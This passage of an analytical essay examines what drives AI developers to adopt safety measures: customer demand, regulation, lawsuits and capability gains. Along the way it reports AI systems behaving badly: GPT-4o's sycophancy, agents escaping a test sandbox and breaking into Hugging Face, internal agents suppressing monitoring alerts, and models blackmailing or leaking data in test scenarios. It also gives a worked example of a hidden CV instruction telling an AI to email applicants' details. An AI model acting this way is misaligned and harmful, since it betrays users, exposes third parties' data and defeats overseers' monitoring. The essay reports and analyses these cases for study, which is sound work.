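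Feedback training rewards whatever its raters approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. OpenAI found a harmless case in 2017, when a simulated robot that was supposed to pick up an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth.

A more serious case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes,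 each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and completed the release on a Friday. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

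Demand worked against safety here. Users' ratings implied that a less flattering model would have a lower *s*, and OpenAI acted on them. But user feedback also contributed to the rollback, so "what users want" depended on how OpenAI measured it. A person may enjoy agreement when rating a single answer but be put off after a weekend of it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither reveals how much lost sales, bad publicity or concern for users drove the reversal.

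In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *‘We Hear You’: OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. He added that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it (Willison, 2025). Plans that included it started at $20 a month (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Users protested again when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in early 2026, and thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live interview with Altman (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

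These users weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. They complained about GPT-5's performance as well as its tone, and they may differ from the many users who didn't complain. Still, cancelled subscriptions are better evidence of what people will pay for than survey answers, and OpenAI responded to the cancellations within days. If these customers valued a model partly because they had grown attached to it, a developer that discourages such attachment can expect to lose some of them.

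Businesses that build on a model can add to this pressure. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Only the business paying for the model negotiates with the developer, not the people using it.

### What business buyers pay for

Companies can test a product more thoroughly than individuals can, and may lose a great deal if it fails, so one would expect them to pay more for safety. In September 2026, some were paying for security. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber et al., 2026) reports interviews with start-up founders who used leading AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which runs computing infrastructure for AI, said the models had partly replaced expensive outside consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town,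 which makes an AI assistant, said continuous security monitoring had become worth its price.

These founders bought protection against attackers, many of whom also use AI, rather than a model that was itself less likely to cause harm. The product they describe is a very capable model, and its skill at finding weaknesses to repair can also be used to find weaknesses to exploit. Greater danger from AI can therefore increase a developer's sales without making its models safer. Dotan and colleagues find it ironic that OpenAI and Anthropic may profit from a problem they helped create. They also expect the work to please both safety-minded and financially ambitious people at those companies.

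The article relies on a few founders, so it is weak evidence of how common such spending is. It does report that corporate security budgets more widely began shifting from older software to AI tools after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring. The spending may not last, since one founder said that many of the weaknesses were in old systems, which a company needs to repair only once. Business customers were also watching costs. Uber had used up its yearly AI budget within months, and later reduced its cost per thousand model requests by almost 34 per cent from the peak. Buyers like this would need a good reason to accept a safeguard that made each request more expensive.

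Defences against hidden instructions are a better example of safety in the model itself, because without them the buyer is the likely victim. An AI assistant receives its user's request and the web pages or files it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a file for a command. For example, a job applicant could put a line of white text on the white background of a CV, telling any AI that reads it to email the other applicants' details to an outside address. A recruiter who asks an assistant to summarise the CV will not see the line, but the assistant may act on it. Developers can train models to ignore such commands, scan files for them, or make the assistant ask permission before it sends anything.

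A buyer can fairly easily estimate what such a defence is worth. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million outside documents a year, 100 of them contain hidden instructions, and the assistant follows those instructions 5 per cent of the time, causing five leaks a year. If each leak costs the company $200,000, a defence that lowers the rate to 1 per cent saves $800,000 a year, and the developer can charge for part of that saving. The company's security team can check the developer's claim by planting instructions in test files and counting how many the assistant follows.

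A procurement department could write such a test into a contract, and an insurer that covers data leaks could make passing it a condition of cover. Cyber insurers already ask whether staff log in with multi-factor authentication. Such terms would be strong evidence of demand for safer models. The purchases that Dotan and colleagues describe are not strong evidence of that demand, because they would have made sense however easily the models were fooled.

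OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode offers an indirect clue. In May 2025 the company already had extensive tests of the "instruction hierarchy", which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Text in a web page or file ranks low, so a model that respects the hierarchy should resist instructions hidden there. It had no comparable test for flattery that could block an update, as the April release had shown. One would expect this difference if paying businesses influence what a developer tests. But obedience is also easier to score than flattery, which alone may explain this.

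Testing works only for failures that happen fairly often. To be 95 per cent confident that an assistant fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a buyer would have to watch it complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure. Few buyers will do this for every supplier they consider. A supplier can win a customer by showing that its model can write a program that a rival's model can't, but it has no comparable way to show that its model leaks data half as often. After a leak, the customer may also use less AI of any kind rather than switch suppliers.

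### Who in the supply chain pays

Either the developer that provides a model or the businesses that build products on it could pay to make it safer, and Tsoy works out how much each would spend. In Tsoy's example, several travel agencies use a chatbot from the same provider, and the chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident costs the agency money through its reputation or through penalties. An agency's cost of producing one unit of its service is

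**a + b/n^β**

where *n* is the amount of data used for safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain with unlimited data, *b* is the extra cost with only the minimum, and *β* determines how quickly data helps. If a = 10, b = 2 and β = 0.5, the cost is 12 when n = 1, 11 when n = 4 and 10.5 when n = 16. Each halving of the avoidable cost takes four times as much data, so at some point more data is no longer worth buying.

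The provider and the agencies both contribute to *n*. An agency's own data is the most relevant but helps only that agency, while the provider's data helps every agency. The provider moves first, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much data to add and how much to sell.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety data than is best for them as a group. An agency that lowers its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. Suppose there are five agencies whose holidays are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that for every dollar an agency gains by reducing its accident costs, the other four lose 57 cents between them, so the industry gains 43 cents. Because each agency considers its own gain and ignores its rivals' losses, with β = 0.5 it ends up with about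 76 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

That may not be too much for society, because travellers also benefit when agencies' costs fall. Judged by travellers' gains plus the industry's profit, the same five agencies collect about 4 per cent too little data. If their holidays were much more alike, they would collect too much by this standard as well.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose more safety data would cost it $300,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of the five agencies. The total benefit of $500,000 exceeds the cost, but if the provider can obtain only half of each agency's gain in fee negotiations, it earns $250,000 and loses $50,000. The agencies would be better off paying enough to cover the cost than going without the data, but once the data exists, each has a reason to bargain for a low fee. Vaccine companies face the same hold-up problem.

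A provider can spend too little without making the product less safe. As long as the agencies collect some data of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and the main loss is that five companies pay separately for what one could have done more cheaply. Safety falls only if the provider's ideal contribution is more than the agencies would choose to contribute on their own. Tsoy also finds that dividing existing liability differently between the provider and its clients changes neither party's spending, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

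Tsoy derives these results from theory and doesn't test them on real companies. The model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. It also assumes that accidents cost the client money. Flattery can break that assumption, since an agency may sell more holidays if its customers enjoy a flattering chatbot. A harm that had no effect on the agency's finances would not change its spending.

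### Harms that buyers notice and harms that fall on others

A customer has a reason to pay for a safeguard if they can tell that it works and would suffer without it. The harms in this section differ on both points:

| Harm | Can a buyer detect it before paying? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores instructions or invents facts | Usually, in a short trial | Mostly the buyer |
| The model obeys hidden instructions | Yes, with planted tests, unless failures are rare | The buyer and the people whose data it holds |
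| The model flatters users or makes them dependent | With difficulty, and some users like it | The user, often slowly |
| The model helps someone attack a stranger | Yes, but the buyer may be the attacker | The stranger |
| The model causes a catastrophe | No | Almost everyone |

Companies put feedback training into their products because customers would pay for what the first row of the table describes. Business buyers are the most likely to pay for the second row too, although a company that leaks its clients' records bears only part of the harm. Customers are much less likely to pay for the other rows. OpenAI acknowledged when it released InstructGPT that the model had become easier to misuse as it became better at following instructions. Customers who want help with an attack will pay for fewer safeguards. Honest customers gain little from a refusal that protects someone else, and they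 may pay less for a model that also refuses some harmless requests.

Fear of being harmed by other people's use of AI does not necessarily create demand for safer models. A company worried about hackers who use AI can pay to repair its own systems, and it gets the full benefit. It would gain almost nothing by paying its AI supplier to block hackers, because they could use another developer's model.

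## Have regulators and courts changed what AI developers do?

Customers rarely pay for safeguards that protect people other than themselves, so whether a developer adopts those safeguards depends heavily on *e*, the penalties and damages it avoids by doing so. Until 2025 few laws dealt with the most severe harms from AI. Several now do, and families and state governments have also sued developers under much older laws.

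### What the rules require

The new laws cover harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, according to a summary by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act generally applies its strictest duties to models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

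| Rule | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Code adds a written safety framework and a report on each model, both sent to the EU's AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
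| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework and 72 hours to report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary: form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadline 31 December 2026 |

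The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta declined and must show compliance in other ways. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted the White House deadline, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to look for effects.

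None of these laws works like the 1979 scrubber standard, which fixed the share of sulphur a new plant had to remove. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow, and then requires the developer to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind this approach. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, checks their claims, and uses the evidence to write better rules later. Even the Illinois auditors will check only whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

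SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine if it leaves out a safeguard. For a single violation, the Californian fine adds $100,000 to *e* and the European fine adds $60 million. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, the European fine alone would justify adopting it, while the Californian fine would barely affect the decision.

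### New duties and old habits

Much of the Code describes practices that companies already said they followed. In July 2025, just before the duties began, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety and security section with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. This is unsurprising, since voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were a source for these laws.

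Stelling and colleagues say they did not assess compliance, so an overlap in wording doesn't prove that companies already do what the rules require. A measure with precedents at five companies could also be new to all other companies. A rule that copies the habits of the most careful developers may change nothing for them and still force the rest to catch up. Economists would not expect such a rule to prompt much invention, but it could speed up adoption a good deal.

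The clearest additions concern how developers deal with outsiders. Under the Code, a developer has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. It should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new high-risk model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days with the model. A company that had promised all this voluntarily could have dropped the promise without paying a fine.

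### What the Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough picture of practice a year later. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected public documents, test results and news reports on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in areas they knew, using 37 indicators in six categories. The experts decided how to weight each indicator, and a company's overall score is the average of its category scores.

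| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai (China) | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
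| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F |

According to the index, all five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws affected at least how detailed the frameworks became. The laws cannot be why such frameworks exist, because OpenAI published its first in December 2023. The new versions are also still vague where a regulator would most want precision. They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release, according to the index. Meanwhile, several of the companies had weakened their pledges to pause development.

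SB 53 may have encouraged some of this vagueness. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a specific promise is riskier than a loose one. For example, a developer that plans to test each model for four weeks before release would risk a fine for any rushed launch if its framework said "four weeks", but would risk very little if it said "adequate time". The index offers no direct evidence that lawyers toned down the frameworks for this reason, and some companies explained their weaker pledges by pointing to competitors. But the incentive exists, and it would grow with the size of the fine.

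Mistral's last place is weak evidence against European regulation, although the institute presents it as an embarrassment for the EU's rules. The AI Act applies to large models deployed in the EU wherever their developer is based, so Mistral's Paris headquarters does not subject it to stricter rules under the Act than its American rivals face. The Code also requires developers to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk. The experts relied mainly on public information, so they could have missed work that a company had shown only to the regulator.

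Mistral disputes the grade on other grounds. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, which businesses can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing safeguards through further training, but it doesn't explain why a developer of open models would publish no safety framework. Axios also notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. The index partly measures agreement with a policy position, since one indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

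The index attributes the three Chinese companies' grades largely to national regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. None of the three had published a full safety framework. The experts received a description of Chinese law along with the evidence on each company, which helped them judge unfamiliar practices fairly but may also have led them to credit the law for whatever they saw. National rules can't explain why DeepSeek scored about half as much as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

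Other comparisons support this conclusion. Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, although both face the same Californian and European laws. Meta had a much better framework than either Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but both did better than Meta on current harms, which the experts judged partly from safety tests of the models. Laws that mainly require documents can improve the documents without making the models much safer.

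### Could a weak rule make AI less safe?

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a well-meant rule could reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer raises safety to a level *d*, and the specialist raises it further to a final level *t*. The model also includes performance, but in the simplest example the two can be worked out separately. The firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their profits from safety are

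**developer: t/2 − d²**

**specialist: t/2 − (t − d)²**

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, because the specialist has to supply the full 0.4. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the hospital gets a less safe product than before. Without the rule, the developer could not have done this profitably, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25.

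A stricter rule avoids the problem. If the minimum were 0.6, the developer would still add nothing, but the final product would be safer than the unregulated one. In this model, safety also never falls when the rule applies only to the developer. Strict rules for both firms give the best results. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome simply by promising to meet these levels, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25.

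Laufer and colleagues prove that if both firms in a game of this type would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak rule on specialists will backfire. But the result depends on assumptions about costs. Tsoy models travel agencies and a chatbot provider, also including competition and fee negotiations, and finds that minimum safety rules never lower total investment.

Costs seem to explain much of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each extra unit of safety costs the specialist more than the last, so it adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer provides. In Tsoy's model, every extra piece of safety data costs the same, so an agency buys data until it reaches a target. If the target is 100, the agency adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 100 when the provider supplies nothing. The provider can therefore leave the work to its clients even without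 a required minimum, and a minimum of 90 gives it no new opportunity to do so. A minimum of 120 raises the total, though Tsoy warns that very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market or lead its clients to stop using its AI model.

Laufer and colleagues, like Tsoy, do not test their model on real companies. Under both models, SB 53 and the Code seem unlikely to backfire in this way, because they regulate the developers of general-purpose AI models. The danger is greater for laws that place weak duties mainly on hospitals, banks and other firms that adapt an AI model for their own use.

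### Marking AI-made content

A hidden mark in an AI-made image lets software recognise where the image came from. The mark mostly protects people the image might deceive, who are rarely the developer's customers. Some customers would prefer not to have it. The Wall Street Journal reported in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It* (2024) that OpenAI had developed a way to mark text but held it back. In a survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it marked text and a rival didn't, so marking lowers *s* for these users.

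Governments have tried to make up for the missing demand by requiring marks on AI-generated content. China has required visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers to make AI-generated content machine-detectable from August 2026. California passed a similar law on images, video and audio in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026.

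Developers had built watermarking tools before any of these laws took effect. Google DeepMind introduced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The prospect of regulation could still have influenced Google, because European legislators were already debating the requirement, and in July 2023 Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would work on watermarking. As a search company, Google also had its own reasons to want to recognise AI-made images.

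Adoption of image marking has lagged far behind its invention. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The study was done before the European duty applied, so it shows how far companies went when they could foresee a rule but did not yet have to obey it. If most of them adopt marking soon after the duty applies, *e* will be the obvious explanation, since the technique has been available for years. The Safety Index credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, but that is weak evidence about the other generators.

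### Protections for minors

Lawsuits seem to have had a faster effect on chatbots' protections for children. The companies faced suits at different times, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, over her teenage son's suicide |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
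| March 2025 | Character.AI gives parents reports on their children's use |
| August 2025 | The parents of another teenager who died by suicide sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI releases parental controls for ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages so that it can apply stricter settings to minors |

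Character.AI and OpenAI each introduced parental controls after families sued them, and OpenAI did so only about a month after it was sued. OpenAI had not added them in the ten months after the first suit against Character.AI, although news of that suit made a similar case foreseeable. A technical advance probably doesn't explain the timing, because parents had been able to restrict phones and game consoles for years. The lawsuits therefore affected the adoption of a familiar safeguard, not its development. Age estimation required more new work.

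Besides creating legal risk, the suits made the deaths widely known, which could have affected sales and the consciences of staff. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) also reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had talked to Sam Altman about the safety of children and found the company responsive. Lawsuits, press coverage and regulators all pushed in the same direction, and we can't separate their effects by looking at the dates.

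Whether these controls protect children well enough is still unsettled. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November at least eight states were suing over harm to children or adults. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

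### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

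The incident is useful as evidence because it came as a shock, so one can look at what OpenAI did before and after the authorities acted:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Announces the incident | |
| 2 August | | The EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers |
| 7 August | Pauses internal work on Astra, an upcoming model | |
| 18 August | Describes new containment measures and keeps its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold | |
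| September | Pauses training after a separate escape on 20 September | California announces an investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 14 October | | News emerges that the AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | Publishes its safeguards for training, internal use and release | |

The first changes slowed OpenAI's work. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. It also isolated its networks more strictly, tested their security continuously and slowed model testing. A new monitoring system was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage models from deceiving people or getting around safeguards.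 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

All of this happened before California announced its investigation, so neither the investigation nor the lawsuit was the immediate cause. Fear of legal trouble may still have contributed. SB 53 had been in force since January, the AI Office gained its powers less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the incident, and a break-in at another company carried an obvious risk of legal action.

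OpenAI had strong reasons to act even without those laws. The agents had compromised parts of its own research systems, so better containment protected the company as well as outsiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new measures to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. The incident's effect is therefore harder to isolate, because OpenAI's view of its next model changed at nearly the same time.

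OpenAI published its safeguards in November, two days after California's lawsuit, but it would have needed longer than that to build them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September escape, which is the obvious reason for the faster stop.

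Repeated failures also changed what OpenAI said others should have to do. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. The subpoena arrived two days later, though the state's investigation was already public.

California's main contribution so far may be the information it has obtained. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No customer, journalist or voluntary index had obtained the higher number. A court has yet to examine the claim, and the company could have had defensible reasons for leaving out minor cases.

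The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance doctrine, neither of which was designed for AI. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta's other requests matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could require containment even when a delay would hurt OpenAI's business.

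Lawsuits can also discourage openness. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. In another, it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If such reports become evidence against the company that wrote them, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer. Mandatory incident reports reduce this problem because a company can't choose to withhold them.

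OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Because California sued only OpenAI, comparing the two companies could eventually help to show how much lawsuits change what developers do. If OpenAI's containment improves much more than Anthropic's over the next few years, the lawsuit will be a plausible reason, although another may be that OpenAI's incidents were more serious.

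Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, and asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The European Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin that month.

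Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, a developer could have no obligations to the AI Office for what a model does during testing, even if it breaks into another company's systems. SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use, but the fines OpenAI and Anthropic could face under it are far smaller than those under the AI Act.

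## How much safety comes as a by-product of more capable models?

Laws and lawsuits work by raising *e*, the penalties and damages a developer avoids by being careful. Better models can also make a safety technique worth adopting by lowering *c*, and some people expect much of the progress in safety to come this way. They may mean that more capable models behave more safely without anyone trying to make them safer, that capability makes new safety techniques possible, or that it makes existing ones cheaper. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

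New and cheaper techniques fit easily into the adoption inequality. A technique that nobody can build has, in effect, an infinite *c*, which a capability advance can lower to a level a developer could accept. Good behaviour that arises as a by-product of capability instead makes techniques less necessary. If models stopped inventing facts as they grew more capable, developers would have less reason to adopt fact-checking tools, and the number of adopted techniques would fall even as safety improved.

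### Safety scores and capability scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' safety with their general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the tests so that all had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most:

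**capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂**

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety test with a similar figure tracks capability about as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. A selection of their results follows, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

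| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Deciding without discrimination | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
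| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined rose closely with capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a general improvement of this kind as progress on safety.

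A safety test can accidentally reward general capability, as some tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy do. Suppose model A is 70 per cent sure of every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time, while model B is 95 per cent sure and right 95 per cent of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly. The Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives A an error of 0.21 and B an error of about 0.05. B therefore looks four times better at judging its own reliability, although the difference comes only from B getting more answers right. Across chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, whereas a measure that isolates the match between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

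A safety test can still be sound when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect, whether the improvement came from safety research or from greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that researchers should leave problems that scaling will solve and work on the ones that will persist.

Differences in safety training can't explain most of the correlation between capability and either TruthfulQA or sycophancy scores. Companies that can afford to train very capable models may also do more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect on safety. But the pattern also appears in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Among base models, the correlation with capability was 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy.

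Newer studies mostly find that greater capability does little to make models behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and users' ratings of the models' general quality. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such acts was −0.44.

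The same models were better at recognising unsafe behaviour by AI agents. When Wang and colleagues showed them records of what an agent had done and asked whether it was unsafe, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. On a test of whether a model will carry out a harmful task itself, the published scores for 18 models imply a correlation of only about 0.1 with their results on hard science questions. Even that correlation may be misleading, because the test measures how much of the harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails will look safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the safest score.

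All these figures are uncertain because the samples are small. One of Wang and colleagues' correlations fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Safety may not even be a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that those meant to measure the same ability usually ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same aspect of safety often did not. Still, the 2024 and 2026 results both suggest that models get better at judging right and wrong as their other abilities improve, but that greater capability does not by itself make them act on those judgments.

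### Techniques that had to wait for better models

A developer can still use a model's understanding to help change its behaviour. Feedback training needs people to rate answers, which is slow and expensive. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, has a model do much of the work of judging harm, using a written list of principles called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, the developer gives the model harmful requests, such as asking how to pick a neighbour's lock. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human ratings, and the rest of the stage works like ordinary feedback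 training.

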